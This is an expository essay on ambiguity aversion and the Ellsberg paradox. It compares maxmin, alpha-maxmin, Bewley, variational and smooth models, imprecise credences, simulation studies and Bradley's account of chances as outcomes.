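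Ellsberg asks about bets on both colours from the same urn, and the stranger can't make both bets bad, so her reason for suspicion no longer applies. If she can choose her colour by tossing a coin after he has filled the urn, her chance of winning is one half even if she is certain he tried to cheat her. Someone who still avoids Urn I for both colours is following the rule where it no longer protects her.

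This explanation differs from the claim that participants distrust the experimenter. Someone who has good reason to suspect a trick is making no mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein are describing people who avoid the bet out of habit, even if they don't suspect a trick.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that ambiguity aversion comes from a habit of avoiding rigged bets. People paid less to bet on the number of seeds in an apple when somebody else had already counted them, and football fans, who have less to fear from a better-informed opponent, are happy to bet on football. But the habit should also make people wary of ambiguity when a gain is unlikely or when they stand to lose, and in those cases they often seek it. If rhesus macaques are also ambiguity averse, it is hard to believe that they learned it from rigged bets. The habit probably explains part of the aversion, but it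 is difficult to say how much.

The argument has a further gap, because even a complete account of where a preference came from wouldn't show that the preference is wrong. People may like sugar because their ancestors were short of calories, but that doesn't make liking it a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's conclusion that the habit is a mistake requires that people want only the money and would drop the habit once they saw that it wasn't earning them more.

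### Paranoid Perry and Cautious Caul

Soares asked what a Bayesian would have to believe or want in order to behave like someone who follows the maxmin rule. His example in an earlier post, also called *Knightian uncertainty* (2014), is a coin that has already landed. "Sir Percy", who stands in for a friend of Soares's, can say only that the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. He can pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads, or for one that pays $1.10 if it landed tails.

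A Bayesian always buys at least one ticket. The heads ticket has a positive expected value if her credence in heads is above about 0.455, and the tails ticket has one if it is below about 0.545. Every credence meets at least one of these conditions. At a credence of one half, each ticket is worth 5 cents more than it costs. Sir Percy judges each ticket by its worst case, an expected loss of 6 cents, and refuses each one. Yet he buys the two together, because the pair guarantees him a profit of 10 cents.

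There is nothing irrational as such about wanting a pair of things and neither of them alone. Soares imagines two potions, each of which makes the drinker ill, though together they give him superpowers. What looks irrational is that no single credence in heads explains Sir Percy's choices. Soares then describes two Bayesians who would make the same choices anyway:

- Paranoid Perry believes that nature decides how to weight the coin after Perry has picked a ticket, and always picks the weighting that is worst for Perry.
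- Cautious Caul believes that every weighting in the range exists in some part of reality, with a copy of Caul in each, and cares only about the copy who faces the worst odds.

Perry has odd beliefs and Caul has odd values, but both maximise expected utility, so Sir Percy's behaviour doesn't show that Bayesian theory can't describe an agent who behaves that way. Perry closely resembles the woman with the stranger's urn, but he is certain of foul play, while she has only a credence in it, which evidence can lower. He is even certain that nature can choose the weighting of a coin that has already landed. The comparison is awkward for defenders of the maxmin rule, though they can say that neither Perry nor Caul accurately represents Sir Percy. Sir Percy can want a bet he can justify under every probability his evidence allows without believing that nature is hostile.

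### Three complaints about the maxmin rule

Soares mainly objects that the rule doesn't make anyone cautious in the ordinary sense. He illustrates this with a game in which the player faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and chooses drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (expected gain $3) | Gain of $2 |
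| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (expected gain $5) | Gain of $10 |

Suppose the player treats the choice of box as ambiguous and the gambles inside as known risks, and cares only about expected dollars. The worst expected gain is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B. The maxmin rule therefore selects drawer A, and she loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. A Bayesian who thinks the boxes are equally likely expects $4 from A and $6 from B, so she takes B.

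The example shows that the rule guards against only one kind of uncertainty, but it is less damaging to the rule than it seems. Most people would avoid drawer A because they mind losing $1,000 more than they value small gains. Soares says that this kind of caution belongs in the utility function. He would refuse to pay $1,000,000 for a ticket worth $2,000,001 if a coin lands heads, or the same price for a matching ticket on tails, but he would buy the two together for a certain profit of one dollar. Someone who follows the maxmin rule can build the same caution into her utilities, and she will then choose drawer B too.

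He also complains that the rule makes it harder to be humble about one's beliefs. Imagine a tennis match that is already over. One player, Anabel, either won or lost, so one might say that the right credence in her victory is either 0 or 1, and it is ambiguous which. If the agent's set of probabilities includes both 0 and 1, then under the maxmin rule the agent must refuse a bet on either player, even at a billion to one, because the worst case for each player is certain defeat.

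That would be absurd, but the agent can avoid it in two ways. She can deny that her set of probabilities should include 0 and 1 just because the facts are settled, since that rule would require everyone to be maximally uncertain about every past event they hadn't witnessed. Or she can toss a coin, as Raiffa suggested, to choose which player to bet on, which gives her an even chance of winning at a billion to one. This second response works only if she thinks of the match as already settled and the coin toss as still open.

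The remaining complaint seems the hardest to answer. Anyone who applies the maxmin rule has to divide her uncertainty into a part she weighs by probability and a part she guards against, and Soares sees no principled way to do this. He thinks people who make the division mistake a limit on their knowledge for a feature of the world. The division is obvious in an urn experiment, because the experimenter tells people some chances and withholds others. Nobody makes the division for an investor or a doctor, who could reach opposite decisions by making it differently.

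### Ideal agents and limited ones

Soares still thinks the maxmin rule can be a useful rule of thumb for people, though not for an ideal reasoner. People are overconfident, most goods are worth less the more of them one has, and strangers who offer bets usually have a motive. In a comment on the earlier post, a reader defends Sir Percy on similar grounds. The reader argues that a busy person can assume ambiguous offers are probably secretly unfair, instead of working out the probability for each one as a perfect Bayesian would, and save the effort for something more important.

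"Rational" can therefore describe either an agent with unlimited time and computing power or one that does well within its limits. Ambiguity aversion may be a mistake for an unlimited agent but good policy for a limited one, especially when other people would gain from her losses. Likewise, an unlimited agent may need single credences where a limited agent can do well without them. If a limited agent puts a probability between 10% and 20%, she can often make her decision without narrowing it further. When the decision depends on the exact figure, she can consider whether a better estimate is worth the effort.

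A limited agent who knows part of what an ideal agent would do can make her own imperfect plan worse by copying that part. Economists have proved, under idealised assumptions, that the optimal tax rate on the highest earner's last dollar is zero. A finance minister who can't calculate where that last dollar falls may do better with a schedule that never reaches zero, even though she knows that the ideal schedule does.

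How far limited computing power excuses the usual choices depends on the problem. According to *Explaining Knightianism on one foot*, the case for Bayesian reasoning is most compelling for small, finite problems and agents with large cognitive resources. A bet on an urn with two colours is a very small, finite problem, so limited computing power is a poor excuse for avoiding Urn I, unless the habit of avoiding ambiguity is so useful elsewhere that the exceptions aren't worth learning.

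### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main argument concerns choices made over time, in which ambiguity-averse people can turn down free information or let money they have already spent affect what they do next. They argued that someone who saw these consequences ought to find her original choices absurd and embarrassing. Two economists replied in the same issue of the journal, from quite different positions.

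Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, accepts the test of embarrassment but denies that ambiguity-averse people must fail it. He requires rational preferences to be transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and never to lead to an option that is worse than another in every state. Beyond this, he thinks theorists should let people reconsider their choices and then take what they say at face value. If people still aren't embarrassed, he thinks a theorist who calls them irrational is only expressing his own taste in theories. Savage, who reportedly kept to the usual choices after careful thought, would pass this test.

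His standard protects people from theorists who mistake their own preferences for rules of reason, but it misses errors that a person can't see. Someone who avoids Urn I out of a habit learned from rigged bets may feel no embarrassment because she doesn't know where the habit came from. The test is more convincing if people reconsider their choice after hearing about Raiffa's coin and the habit explanation. Teaching people about the Ellsberg paradox has been found to reduce their aversion without removing it, which suggests that some would change their minds and others would not.

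Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the existing models fail to show why the usual choices are a rational response to ambiguity. Most of these models drop the sure-thing principle and treat the attitude to ambiguity as a taste, so they give no way to distinguish a reasoned response to poor evidence from confusion about probabilities. But he doesn't conclude that ambiguity is an illusion. He thinks a person may have good grounds for leaving several sets of probabilities open, and that she should then look for a choice she can defend without arbitrarily favouring one of them.

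He illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager in which many jealous gods each demand exclusive worship. The figures are utilities.

| | The god of the chosen faith exists | Another god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular life | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Life in the chosen faith | +9 | −11 | −1 |

Blaise, who has to choose, knows nothing that favours one god over another. The faithful life beats the secular one only if he gives the god he picks a probability above 5%. With more than 20 faiths to choose from, he can't give every god that much. Picking one anyway would mean acting on a hope that he has no more reason to place in that god than in the others. Choosing at random is no better. With m faiths, if one of the gods exists, his expected utility is

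(1/m) · 9 + ((m − 1)/m) · (−11) = −11 + 20/m,

which is below −10 once m is greater than 20. Blaise concludes that he should live a secular life, and he gets there without settling how likely it is that any god exists.

A Bayesian can reach the same answer by giving all the gods equal credence, so the example doesn't refute the single-credence view. But it does answer the claim that anyone who has to act might as well pick some reasonable credence, because some of the credences Blaise could pick would be arbitrary in a way he can recognise and avoid. A drawback of Nehring's approach is that its recommendations can depend on which other options are available, and many theorists think rational choices should not depend on this. Nehring regards ambiguity aversion as only "semi-rational", the result of insisting on consistent choices where the evidence is too thin to support them.

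In their rejoinder, Al-Najjar and Weinstein conceded a point about beliefs but stood by their criticism of the models. They credited the founders of the ambiguity literature with exposing a weakness in the Bayesian method, which doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. Symmetry supports a particular belief about Urn I, but not about the smoker's risk of heart disease, which online calculators estimate differently. Savage's postulates require only that he choose as if he had settled on a probability.

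## The view that it is a proper response to thin evidence

On the view that ambiguity aversion is a proper response to thin evidence, the smoker needn't settle on a single probability of heart disease. He can have an imprecise credence, a state of belief represented by a set of probability functions instead of one, and choose cautiously because the set is wide. Defenders of this view have to show both that his evidence justifies no single probability and that he should then give extra weight to the unfavorable probabilities in the set.

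### What a single credence leaves out

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 that a coin she has never seen will land heads. She then watches 50 tosses, 25 of which land heads. Her credence is still 0.5, though she has learned a good deal about the coin. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) describes such cases using the economist John Maynard Keynes's distinction between the balance of evidence, which is the direction it points, and its weight, which is how much relevant information it contains. The 50 tosses add weight without changing the balance.

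An imprecise credence can represent the difference. If the woman's credence in heads initially ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, the tosses might narrow it to between 0.17 and 0.83. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the standard method, which is to update each probability function in the set that represents the credence separately on the new evidence. This usually narrows the range but sometimes widens it, which philosophers call dilation.

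A single probability function also reflects the added weight of evidence, through the woman's credences about how biased the coin is. But as with the colours in Ellsberg's urn, this does not affect which bets a Bayesian should accept on the next toss.

Defenders of imprecise credences also complain that a precise number would be arbitrary. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, in which Elga argues against imprecise credences, quotes two philosophers who defend them. James Joyce called them "the proper response to unspecific evidence", and Isaac Levi thought that a numerically definite judgement could be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler developed this complaint between 2008 and 2010. In Gilboa and Marinacci's summary, if someone has good reasons for her number, other people should accept it too.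 If she doesn't, and they have different numbers, she should wonder why she is basing an important decision on hers, and it would be more rational to admit that she doesn't know.

Bayesians have traditionally chosen probabilities by the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the agent has no reason to tell apart. It works for Urn I but not for most real problems. In Gilboa and Marinacci's example, Mary doesn't know whether the world will warm by at least 4 degrees in the next ten years. If she gives that a probability of one half because she is ignorant, she should do the same for at least 5 degrees. But then she has to give zero probability to warming between 4 and 5 degrees, which her ignorance doesn't support.

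Not every example of this kind succeeds. Peden and colleagues say that a Bayesian who gives each toss of an unknown coin a 0.5 probability of heads will be almost certain that about half of 1,000 tosses will land heads. That is true only if she treats the tosses as independent. If she instead considers every bias equally likely, she gives the same probability to every number of heads from 0 to 1,000.

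Arbitrary choices aren't always mistakes. A shopper who takes one of several identical tins does nothing wrong, because the tins are equally good. But different probabilities of heart disease can lead to different treatments, so the complaint has some force whenever the decision depends on which probability is chosen.

Joyce also holds that credences are rational or irrational because of their accuracy, meaning how close they are to the truth. For precise credences there are strictly proper scoring rules, under which an agent always expects her actual credence to score better than any other. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use a theorem that no such rule exists for imprecise credences to argue that Joyce can't keep both this view and his defense of imprecise credences. This is a problem for anyone who wants to justify imprecise credences by their accuracy,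 but Levi's complaint about arbitrary numbers doesn't depend on that justification.

### The maxmin rule

An imprecise credence does not by itself recommend any bet, so its defenders need a rule of choice. The best known is the maxmin rule, to which Gilboa and Schmeidler gave its standard form in 1989. With C as the agent's set of probability functions, the rule ranks each act f by its lowest expected utility:

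V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) · u(f(s)).

In the three-colour urn, let b be the chance of black, which leaves 2/3 − b for yellow. Suppose C contains a probability function for every b from 0 to 2/3. With the utility of $100 set at 1 and that of $0 at 0, the bets compare as follows:

| Bet | Expected utility | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | b | 0 | 2/3 |
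| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent prefers red to black, because 1/3 is more than 0, and prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", because 2/3 is more than 1/3. These are the usual choices, and the maxmin rule can produce both because it uses a different probability function for each bet. The agent values the bet on black as if the urn had no black balls, and the bet on "red or yellow" as if it had no yellow ones.

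She could make the same choices with a narrower set. If she considered only values of b within one percentage point of 1/3, she would still value black less than red, and "red or yellow" less than "black or yellow". The usual choices therefore show that her set extends to both sides of 1/3, but not how far.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's main result identifies the preferences that fit the rule. In their framework the outcome of an act can be a lottery with known chances, so an agent can mix two acts. A mixture of f and h gives her, in each state, the outcome of f with chance t and the outcome of h with chance 1 − t. Expected utility theory requires an axiom called independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle. Under this axiom, mixing two acts with the same third act never changes which of them she prefers:

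f is better than g if and only if tf + (1 − t)h is better than tg + (1 − t)h.

Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this requirement only when h is constant, meaning it gives the same lottery in every state. They call the weaker axiom certainty-independence.

Raiffa's coin shows why an ambiguity-averse person would reject the stronger axiom. Suppose she is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from Urn I. An equal mix of the two bets gives her an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Mixing the bet on black with itself changes nothing. Independence requires her to be indifferent between the two results, but she prefers the even chance because the bet on black hedges the bet on red. Mixing a bet with a constant act provides no hedge, so she has no such reason to reject the weaker axiom.

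Under a separate axiom, uncertainty aversion, an agent who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who satisfies these two axioms and a few standard ones, such as having complete and transitive preferences, chooses as if following the maxmin rule with some set C. If she also satisfies full independence, the set contains only one function and she is an ordinary Bayesian.

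The theorem shows that ambiguity-averse choices can follow a consistent rule, so they need not be merely confused. But it doesn't show that the rule is rational. It takes aversion to uncertainty as an axiom, which a Bayesian who thinks the aversion is a mistake would reject.

### Hope, caution and staying put

The alpha-maxmin rule also takes the best case into account. It values an act at

a · (lowest expected utility) + (1 − a) · (highest expected utility),

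where a, a number from 0 to 1, measures the agent's pessimism. At a = 1 it is the maxmin rule. In the three-colour urn the bet on black is worth (1 − a) · 2/3, which is less than 1/3 only if a is greater than one half. The same condition makes "red or yellow" worse than "black or yellow". The usual choices thus require an agent who gives more weight to the worst case than to the best, but not one who ignores the best.

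This rule can explain why many people avoid ambiguity at even odds but seek it when a gain is unlikely. Take an agent with a = 0.6 who thinks that an urn's colours could be mixed in any way. She values a bet on any one colour at 0.4, whether the urn has two colours or ten. She therefore prefers a known even chance to the ambiguous bet when there are two colours, but prefers the ambiguous bet to a known one-in-ten chance when there are ten. Under the maxmin rule, she would avoid the ambiguous urn in both cases. A value of 0.4 is implausibly high for one colour in ten, but a narrower set of probabilities would lower it.

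The better-fitting rule has two drawbacks. Evidence might determine which probabilities the agent should consider, but it can't determine how pessimistic she should be about them. The rule has also been surprisingly hard to derive from axioms. According to Gilboa and Marinacci, one derivation allows only a = 0 or a = 1 when the number of states is finite.

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley kept the independence axiom but dropped the assumption that an agent can always compare two acts. In his model, she prefers f to g only if f has the higher expected utility under every probability function in her set. If f is higher under some functions and g under others, she has no preference between them, and she stays with her present course until an alternative has higher expected utility under every function.

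Sir Percy, whose probability of heads ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, illustrates how Bewley's rule differs from the maxmin rule. A ticket that pays $1.10 on heads is worth between 44 and 66 cents to him. Under either rule, he refuses to buy it for 50 cents. If he already owns the ticket and someone offers him 50 cents for it, he sells under the maxmin rule, because he values it at 44 cents, but keeps it under Bewley's rule, because it is worth more than 50 cents at some of his probabilities.

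Under Bewley's rule, what Sir Percy ends up with can therefore depend on what he started with. Gilboa and Marinacci think this may describe organisations well, but note that many people consider it less than rational. The rule also doesn't explain Ellsberg's choices. Black is a better bet than red if b is above 1/3 and a worse one if b is below 1/3, so an agent who holds neither ticket can't rank them. If she already held the ticket on black, she would keep it rather than swap it for red.

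*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines the two rules in a single agent. The paper calls a choice objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every function in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's. An agent could use Bewley's test where it gives an answer, and the maxmin rule where it doesn't but she still has to choose. Her choices would then no longer depend on where she starts, but she would again need to justify looking at the worst case.

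### Who decides what goes into the set

An experimenter who describes an urn tells people which chances are possible, but outside the laboratory someone has to decide which to include. The smoker's five calculators put his risk at 25%, 25%, 27%, 50% and 53%. If he treats that range as his set of possible chances and follows the maxmin rule, he decides about insurance as if his risk were 53%. If he then adds an estimate of 80% from a sixth, badly designed calculator, he decides as if his risk were 80%, although the other five estimates haven't changed. A Bayesian who simply averaged the estimates would move from 36% to about 43%.

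He could leave out the sixth calculator because it is badly designed, but he will meet borderline cases, and under the maxmin rule one of them can settle the decision. So the complaint about arbitrary numbers also applies to the ends of his range. A defender can reply that a range claims less than a number, and that small changes at its ends often make no difference to what he should do, though small changes in a Bayesian's credence often make no difference either. The case for a range is most convincing where the evidence sets the limits, as in the urn.

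Economists have also developed rules that don't require a sharp boundary. In the variational model, which Gilboa and Marinacci describe, every probability function p carries a penalty c(p), which is larger for functions that the agent takes less seriously. She values an act at

V(f) = min over all p of [Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) + c(p)].

A far-fetched probability function affects an agent's choice only if it makes the act look bad enough to outweigh the function's penalty. The maxmin rule is the special case in which the penalty is zero for functions inside the agent's set and infinite for those outside it. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a version in which the penalty grows with a function's distance from a reference model. This is a sensible way to allow for errors in a model, but it presupposes a best guess, which someone with thin evidence may not have.

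### Why attend to the worst case

Gilboa and Marinacci acknowledge that the maxmin rule can look "almost paranoid", since no one is trying to make the agent lose. One reason to use it anyway is that it gives her the highest guaranteed expected utility, provided that the true chances lie within her set. Similarly, computer scientists often judge algorithms by their worst case because average performance depends on assumptions about which inputs will turn up.

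However, a guarantee can mean giving up a much larger possible gain. Suppose one bet has a 31% chance of winning and another has a chance somewhere between 30% and 90%. The maxmin rule selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 59 percentage points to avoid a possible loss of one. Thin evidence does not seem to require this choice.

Gilboa and Marinacci reply that the set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem needn't contain everything the agent thinks possible. The theorem only describes how she chooses, and her set can reflect both her information and her attitude to uncertainty. She might know that a chance lies between 30% and 90% but act as if it lay between 50% and 70%, in which case she would take the second bet.

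This makes the rule less extreme, but it weakens the argument from evidence. If the set contains every probability the evidence allows, the rule is often far too pessimistic. If the agent narrows the set to suit her temperament, the evidence alone no longer explains her caution, and two people with the same evidence can reasonably make different choices. Defenders could accept this and say thin evidence permits ambiguity aversion without requiring it.

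The smooth model avoids the fixation on the worst case by giving some weight to every possible chance. With μ(p) as the agent's probability that p is the correct function, it values an act at

V(f) = Σ μ(p) · φ(Σ p(s) · u(f(s))),

where the function φ expresses her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, she is a Bayesian. The more it curves downwards, the more the bad cases count, and with extreme curvature the model approaches the maxmin rule. But she now needs a probability for each probability function. If she has those, she could average them into a single credence, so her evidence no longer prevents her from having one. Her aversion then looks more like a taste than a response to missing information.

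### Learning from a wide set

A set of probability functions wide enough to express complete ignorance can make learning impossible, a problem philosophers call inertia. Suppose an agent's set includes functions that assign probability 1 to a coin always landing heads, or always tails, and others that give so much weight to a particular bias that evidence hardly changes them. Peden and colleagues point out that even after 100 heads in a row, the agent's credence in heads on the next toss would still range from 0 to 1.

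A rule called Alpha Cut deals with inertia by removing probability functions that predicted the evidence poorly. The agent finds the function that gave the evidence the highest probability, then drops any function that gave the evidence less than a fixed fraction of that probability, say three quarters. The set shrinks as evidence comes in, so she can begin in complete ignorance and still learn.

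Peden and colleagues argue that the rule can shrink the set much too fast. An agent who sees the coin land heads once rules out a fair coin, because the best function gave heads a probability of 1 and a fair coin gave it only one half. A lower fraction would avoid this for a coin, but even a fraction of one half would rule out a fair six-sided die after one roll.

They also claim that the rule can then stop narrowing the range. In the version they tested, the lower end of the range for heads is three quarters of the upper end, so an agent who began in complete ignorance would still have a range of 0.75 to 1 after 200 heads in a row. This seems to be a fault of that version, because if she applied the threshold to all 200 tosses together, she would rule out every chance of heads below about 0.9986.

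Simulated betting gives a more practical test. In each game, a player saw four more tosses of a coin and could then bet on heads or tails, at odds that varied at random, or abstain. Each coin lasted for 1,000 games. A Bayesian player began by treating every bias as equally likely. The imprecise players began with credences from 0.01 to 0.99. They used an alpha-maxmin rule that gave the best case three times the weight of the worst, because this rule had outperformed others for imprecise players in earlier studies. The imprecise players did as well as the Bayesian when the coin was fair or moderately biased, but worse when it was strongly biased. Alpha Cut made no significant difference.

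Suppose a coin has landed heads eight times out of nine, and a ticket paying $1 costs 70 cents for heads or 30 cents for tails. The Bayesian's credence in heads is about 0.82, so she buys heads. The imprecise player's credence in heads runs from 0.08 to 0.98. He gives most weight to the best case for each ticket, which makes the cheaper one look better, so he buys tails. A player using the maxmin rule would buy neither, because each ticket loses money in its worst case.

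These results are a reason not to make the set as wide as possible. They are weaker evidence about ambiguity aversion, because the imprecise players were optimists. The earlier studies suggest, though, that more cautious players would have earned even less. The test also favored the Bayesian, because the coins' biases were spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, much as she assumed at the start.

### Which rules survive

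A rule that looks poor for one person alone may do better among other people. In *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, Galeazzi and Rich (2025) tested this with simulated populations whose agents used different rules. Each run had 400 randomly generated decision problems, each with a random set of probability functions. Maxmin agents used the whole set, while agents who maximised expected utility drew one function from it at random. Another type minimised regret by choosing the act with the smallest worst-case shortfall, meaning the most its expected utility could fall below that of the best available act under any function in the set. After every 50 rounds, the least successful tenth of the population died, and more successful types were more likely to replace them.

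The results depended heavily on the kind of problem:

| Problem | Which types did best |
|---|---|
| One agent, three options | Regret minimisers |
| One agent, five or seven options | Expected utility maximisers |
| Random games between two agents, three options | Expected utility, maxmin and regret types about equally |
| Random games between two agents, seven options | Expected utility maximisers overall, though the others sometimes survived |
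| Coordination games | Maxmin agents or regret minimisers |

In a coordination game, each player does best by matching the other's action, as when two people are trying to meet. Maxmin agents or regret minimisers took over the population in every run of the basic coordination games. An example from Galeazzi and Rich shows how this can happen. The numbers are the agent's own payoffs.

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
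|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent chooses B | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Agent chooses C | 2 | 2 | 10 |

A maxmin agent with no idea what the other player will do chooses C, which guarantees a payoff of at least 2. A regret minimiser also chooses C. An expected utility maximiser who thinks the other player's three actions are equally likely chooses A, which has an average payoff of 5, compared with about 4.7 for C. Agents of the same type therefore coordinate, and maxmin agents also coordinate with regret minimisers.

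Expected utility maximisers might have lost only because their randomly drawn beliefs differed. Galeazzi and Rich tested this by giving them all the same belief in each game, but the maximisers still rarely survived. They often coordinated on a poor outcome, like two friends who would rather meet at the bar but both go to the bathroom because each expects the other to be there.

This is good evidence that ambiguity-averse rules can be useful when people need to coordinate, and it might help explain why the aversion is common. It gives less support to the claim that thin evidence justifies the usual urn choices. People choosing from Ellsberg's urn aren't trying to match another player's choice, and maxmin agents did badly in the problems they faced alone. The simulations also left out a stronger Bayesian, who averages the functions in the set instead of picking one at random.

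## The view that it expresses a preference about chances or knowledge

Someone who bets on a red ball may want a decent chance of winning as well as the $100 itself, or she may dislike having money depend on a question she can't answer. If so, a table of dollar amounts leaves out part of what she is choosing between, and her choices may fit Savage's theory once the outcomes include that part.

### Chances as outcomes

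Bradley reduces Ellsberg's three-colour urn to three balls. One is red and each of the others is black or yellow, so the urn has three possible compositions. He treats the composition as the state and the chance of winning $100 as the outcome:

| Bet | One red, two black | One of each colour | One red, two yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
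| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose the chooser gives each composition a credence of 1/3. Her average chance of winning is then 1/3 whether she bets on red or on black, and 2/3 with either of the other bets. If only the average mattered to her, she would be indifferent within each pair. But let U(x) be the utility to her of having a chance x of the $100. If she maximises expected utility and prefers red to black, then

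U(1/3) > ⅓U(2/3) + ⅓U(1/3) + ⅓U(0).

Multiplying by 3 and rearranging gives

U(1/3) − U(0) > U(2/3) − U(1/3).

If she also prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", then

U(2/3) > ⅓U(1/3) + ⅓U(2/3) + ⅓U(1),

and the same steps give

U(2/3) − U(1/3) > U(1) − U(2/3).

Ellsberg's choices therefore require both inequalities. Going from no chance to a one-third chance must be worth more to her than going from one third to two thirds, and that must be worth more than going from two thirds to certainty. So additional chance has diminishing value for her, as additional money does for most people. The square root function, for example, has this shape and gives the four chances utilities of 0, 0.58, 0.82 and 1. The bet on red is then worth 0.58, and the bet on black is worth only (0 + 0.58 + 0.82)/3, or about 0.46.

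She will also want to hedge. If she tosses a coin to decide between betting on black and betting on yellow, her chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the urn contains. She prefers this to either bet alone, and economists usually identify ambiguity aversion by this preference for mixtures.

The earlier proof that no probabilities fit Ellsberg's choices holds if winning $100 is equally good whatever the chance of winning was. Bradley's chooser thinks its value depends on that chance, so her outcomes have the form "win $100 after having had a chance x of winning".

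### What caring about chances commits her to

Bradley keeps Savage's theory but has to give up the orthodox claim, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, that a chance x of a good is worth x times the good. If that claim were true, the three steps in chance from 0 to 1 would be equally valuable, and Ellsberg's choices would be impossible. In a 2014 draft, Bradley calls this a trilemma, because nobody can accept both theories as standards of rationality and also regard Ellsberg's choices as rational.

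He doesn't need to reject von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for ranking lotteries, at least when there is a single prize. Anyone who always prefers a larger chance of the prize to a smaller one ranks those lotteries in the same order, whatever the shape of U. The shape affects their ranking only when they don't know which chance they have.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, identify the assumption that has to go. They call it Chance Neutrality: once a person knows whether something happened, she shouldn't care how likely it was. Suppose she learns that her chance of winning is x. By a principle that the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle, her credence in winning should then be x as well. With W(x) as the utility of winning after having had that chance, and L(x) as the utility of losing after it,

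U(x) = x · W(x) + (1 − x) · L(x).

Under Chance Neutrality, neither W nor L depends on x, so U rises in a straight line. If someone's U is curved, she must therefore care what her chance was even after she knows the result.

She may not have to care very much. Suppose winning always has utility 1, and losing after a chance x has utility 0.2x. Then U(x) = x + 0.2x(1 − x), which has the right shape. Any positive number in place of 0.2 would also work. Someone who thinks all 101 mixtures in Urn I equally likely, and still prefers an urn with 49 red balls in 100, needs a number above about 0.12. Losing after an even chance would then be worth about 6% as much as winning, which is high for a lost bet on a coloured ball but not absurd. If U(x) is instead the square root of x, losing after a one-third chance has to be worth 37% as much as winning.

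Stefánsson and Bradley defend this kind of concern with two examples. A mountain climber doesn't want to die, but thinks a climb with no risk of death is hardly worth doing. Bob doesn't want his father's spare watch, but is outraged when his father decides to give it to Bob's sibling, and is satisfied once his father agrees to toss a coin for it. One could reply that the climber really wants excitement and Bob really wants fair treatment. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that the climber would value an equally exciting simulated climb much less, and that having a chance of getting the watch is part of what fair treatment means to Bob.

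The examples make it plausible that a sensible person can care about chances for their own sake. They are less helpful in urn cases, where a good chance doesn't bring honour or fair treatment.

Bradley's 2014 draft also supports this view by appealing to the common belief that, when two people have equal claims to something indivisible, it is better to draw lots than to give it to one of them. If each person values a one-half chance of getting it at more than half the value of having it, drawing lots produces more total utility. Oddly, though, if one person values a chance x at √x and the other values it at x, total utility is greatest when the first gets only a one-quarter chance. Bradley suggests that what is good for people might not vary with their attitudes in this way. Fairness also explains why drawing lots seems better, and that explanation doesn't have this problem.

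### The smooth model and its interpretation

The smooth model comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. It averages an act's possible expected utilities after putting each of them through φ, the function for the agent's attitude to ambiguity. Suppose she thinks Urn I holds either 25 or 75 red balls in 100, with equal credence, and that φ is the square root. With the utility of $100 set at 1 and that of $0 at 0, a bet on red is worth

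½√0.25 + ½√0.75 ≈ 0.683.

She values a bet on red from Urn I the same as a known chance of about 46.7% (0.683²). She values a bet on black equally, so she prefers an urn with 47 winning balls to either bet on Urn I. If she thought instead that Urn I held either 40 or 60 red balls, the equivalent known chance would be 49.5%, and she would choose Urn I over an urn with 49 winning balls.

Her attitude, φ, is the same in both cases, and only her beliefs differ. In the model, ambiguity is part of the agent's beliefs and aversion to it is part of her attitude, and Klibanoff and colleagues regard this separation as a key feature. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later derived the model from axioms. They also studied the case in which the agent believes that data could reveal the true probabilities, as a long run of draws with replacement would reveal the proportions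 in an urn.

When there is one prize, the smooth model and Bradley's theory have the same formula, with φ in place of U, but φ means something different in each. On Bradley's reading, Klibanoff and colleagues treat expected utility as the proper measure of a lottery's value and attribute the curvature of φ to a psychological dislike of ambiguity. For Bradley, φ measures how desirable a given chance of the prize is, and the agent has no additional dislike of unknown odds.

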